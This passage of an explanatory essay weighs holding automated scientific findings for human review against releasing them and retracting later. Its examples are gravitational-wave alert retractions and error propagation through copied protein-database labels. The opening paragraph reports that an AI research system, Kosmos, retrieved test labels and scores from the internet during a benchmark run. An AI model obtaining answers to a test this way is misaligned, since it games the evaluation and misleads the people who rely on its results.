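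A rerun also gives the system another attempt. The developers reran DiscoveryAgent's autonomous version, which came third out of 113 methods, but excluded a competing system, Kosmos, from this comparison because its run had retrieved test labels and scores from the internet. They may have had no way to restore Kosmos to an earlier state, but it would have been fairer to give both systems a clean second run.

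### Releasing first and withdrawing later

The alternative to a human checkpoint is to release a finding at once and withdraw it if people reject it. Public alerts from the gravitational-wave detectors LIGO, Virgo and KAGRA follow this policy because some of what astronomers want to see fades quickly, such as a kilonova, the glow that two neutron stars can produce when they collide. The kilonova seen in 2017 peaked after one to two days and then dimmed by one magnitude a day, losing about 60% of its brightness each day (Davis, Yarbrough and colleagues, 2026, *Rapid data quality investigations of gravitational-wave events*).

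LIGO/Virgo/KAGRA's *Data Analysis*, a page of the user guide for astronomers, sets out the sequence:

1. Search software finds a candidate and estimates how often noise would produce one like it.
2. If that rate is low enough, the system sends preliminary alerts within 1 to 10 minutes, without human approval.
3. For significant candidates, instrument scientists and data analysts examine the data, the state of the detectors and the behaviour of the software.
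4. Within 24 hours, the collaboration confirms the candidate with an "Initial" alert or withdraws it with a "Retraction" alert.
5. Later updates refine the position in the sky and other estimates.

Sharma Chaudhary, Toivonen and colleagues (2026), in *Low-latency gravitational wave alert infrastructure and new data products for multi-messenger astronomy*, report a median of 30.4 seconds between the merger and the alert during the fourth observing run. In a rehearsal with simulated signals, the software typically requested human vetting after 13 seconds and sent the alert after 26, without waiting for a response. Davis and colleagues put the minimum time for a human decision in the previous run at about 20 minutes, so holding every alert for a person would have made alerts roughly 40 times slower.

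#### How many alerts were wrong?

The fourth run lasted from May 2023 to November 2025 and produced roughly 250 candidates in real time, according to the Max Planck Institute for Gravitational Physics' *LIGO-Virgo-KAGRA Collaboration successfully wraps up its fourth Observing Run*. *GWTC-5.0* gives detailed counts for its second part, from April 2024 to January 2025:

| Significant alerts, second part of the fourth run | Number |
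|---|---|
| Retracted | 9 |
| Not retracted, and in the catalogue's stricter list after reanalysis | 94 |
| Not retracted, and not in the stricter list | 11 |
| Total | 114 |

Three of the nine retracted alerts came from early-warning searches, which look for a signal before the merger, and the full searches did not confirm them. The other six were each significant in only one search program.

The collaboration sets its threshold for significant merger alerts to allow about one false alarm a month. That is about ten over the nearly ten-month period, close to the nine alerts it retracted. But the number of retractions does not measure the number of errors, because vetting did not remove the 11 alerts in the third row, which may include noise as well as real but weak signals. Davis and colleagues explain that reviewers demand strong evidence before rejecting a candidate because they do not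 want to discard a real signal.

The retractions seem to have been sound. The later reanalysis, with better calibration and more time, found none of the nine retracted candidates again, even at a very loose threshold. *GWTC-3* (2021) reports that none of the 16 retracted candidates from the second half of the third run reached the catalogue's threshold. None of these 25 retractions appears to have been a mistake, so the true share of mistaken retractions is probably below about 11%. But the reanalysis used data from the same detectors, so it is not a fully independent check.

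*Virgo Detector Characterization and Data Quality* (2022) reports that the collaboration retracted 24 of 80 public alerts (30%) in the whole third run. In the second part of the fourth run, it retracted 8%. More sensitive detectors find more real signals, which by itself lowers the share, but retractions also fell from about two a month to one. *The MBTA Pipeline for Detecting Compact Binary Coalescences* (2025), written by the team behind one search program, attributes the decrease to better handling of glitches, which are short bursts of detector noise.

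An alert that nobody retracts has not necessarily passed a human check. The software also sends low-significance alerts, about 1,700 in the second part of the run, that nobody vets. A recipient who took the lack of a retraction as approval would therefore accept many alerts caused by noise.

### When to hold and when to release

A simple calculation can compare the two policies. Let *b* be the base rate and *c* the reviewers' catch rate. Let *D* be the cost of delaying a true finding until the review is over, and *E* the harm a false finding does between its release and its withdrawal, including any lasting damage. Errors that reviewers miss do the same harm under both policies, so only the ones they catch matter here. Releasing first is better if

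*bD* > (1 − *b*)*cE*.

If the 105 alerts that stood were real and the 9 retracted ones were false, the condition becomes 105*D* > 9*E*. Releasing first is better if delaying a real signal does more than about a twelfth as much harm as a false alarm.

Delay matters much more for some mergers than for others, though. Most involve two black holes and usually leave nothing for ordinary telescopes to see. *GWTC-5.0* found no new neutron-star mergers in the second part of the run, and astronomers reported no confident counterparts to any of its candidates. Speed therefore produced no confirmed sighting in those ten months, but it can still be worth having in case a visible merger occurs.

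False alarms can also waste telescope time. Sharma Chaudhary and colleagues describe BBHBot, a program that reads the public alerts and books time on a survey telescope in California when a candidate looks promising. It scheduled observations of six candidates in the last months of the run. If an alert is retracted, observations still on the schedule can be cancelled, but the telescope time already used is lost.

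The balance comes out differently for other findings:

| Finding | Cost of waiting | Harm if wrong | Can a withdrawal undo it? | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave alert | High if there is a glow to see | Wasted telescope time | Mostly | Release, then withdraw if necessary |
| Proof of an old conjecture | Usually low | Other proofs may build on it | Yes, if someone tracks them | Hold, or release it marked "unchecked" |
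| Function of a protein in a public database | Usually low | Other databases copy it | Rarely | Hold |
| Change to a patient's dose | Depends on the illness | Injury | No | Hold, unless waiting is more dangerous |

Releasing first works for gravitational waves partly because the recipients expect retractions and get them through the same channels as the alerts. Without such a channel, *E* can be much larger than it looks, because people keep using the finding long after it is withdrawn.

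Automated vetting could shorten the time that alerts are held. Davis and colleagues tested software that aims to deliver data-quality results within five minutes. On alerts from the third run, it identified 96% of the problems that people had reported, with a 24% false alarm rate. The software is useful for drawing a reviewer's attention to a problem, but holding every alert it flags would delay many real signals. The 96% measures agreement with the earlier reviewers, so it doesn't show how many problems both they and the software missed.

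### When nobody tracks the copies

Protein databases show how errors spread when a finding is withdrawn but copies of it are not. Laboratories have tested the function of only a small fraction of known proteins. For most of the rest, software finds a similar protein whose function is already labeled and copies the label. But similar proteins can have different functions, so the copied label may be wrong, and other programs may then copy it to more proteins.

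Suppose three new entries copy a wrong label, three more copy each of those, and so on for five rounds in total. The database now contains 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 363 wrong copies. If a curator corrects the original, all 363 remain unless each one records where its label came from.

Schnoes, Brown and colleagues (2009), in *Annotation Error in Public Databases*, measured how often databases gave wrong function labels to enzymes from 37 families whose functions were well known from experiments. Swiss-Prot, which human curators maintain, had almost no errors in most of the families. The families belonged to six larger groups, and in three other large databases the average error rate for a group ranged from 5% to 63%. In 10 of the 37 families, more than 80% of the labels in at least one database were wrong. The most common error was a label more specific than the evidence supported. In one of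 the databases, the share of wrong labels rose between 1993 and 2005.

The Swiss-Prot results suggest that careful curation works, but it is slow, and automatically labelled collections are far larger. The 37 families came from groups in which similar proteins perform different reactions, so the error rates don't apply to all proteins.

Rembeza and Engqvist (2021) later found the same pattern in another group of enzymes. In *Experimental and computational investigation of enzyme functional annotations*, they tested 122 proteins from a single class in the laboratory. From the results and the proteins' structural features, they inferred that at least 78% of the sequences in the class had the wrong label. The share of wrong labels had again grown over time. They also analysed a whole enzyme database by computer and found that nearly 18% of sequences had no similarity to any experimentally tested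 member of their assigned class and did not share its structural building blocks. These labels are suspicious, though some could still be right.

Neither study traced every wrong label back to the entry it came from, so we can't tell how many errors were copied and how many were new errors made by programs. If a database stored the source of each label, its users could distinguish the two. The database could also send a correction to every copy, or at least return the copies to candidate status until someone had checked them.
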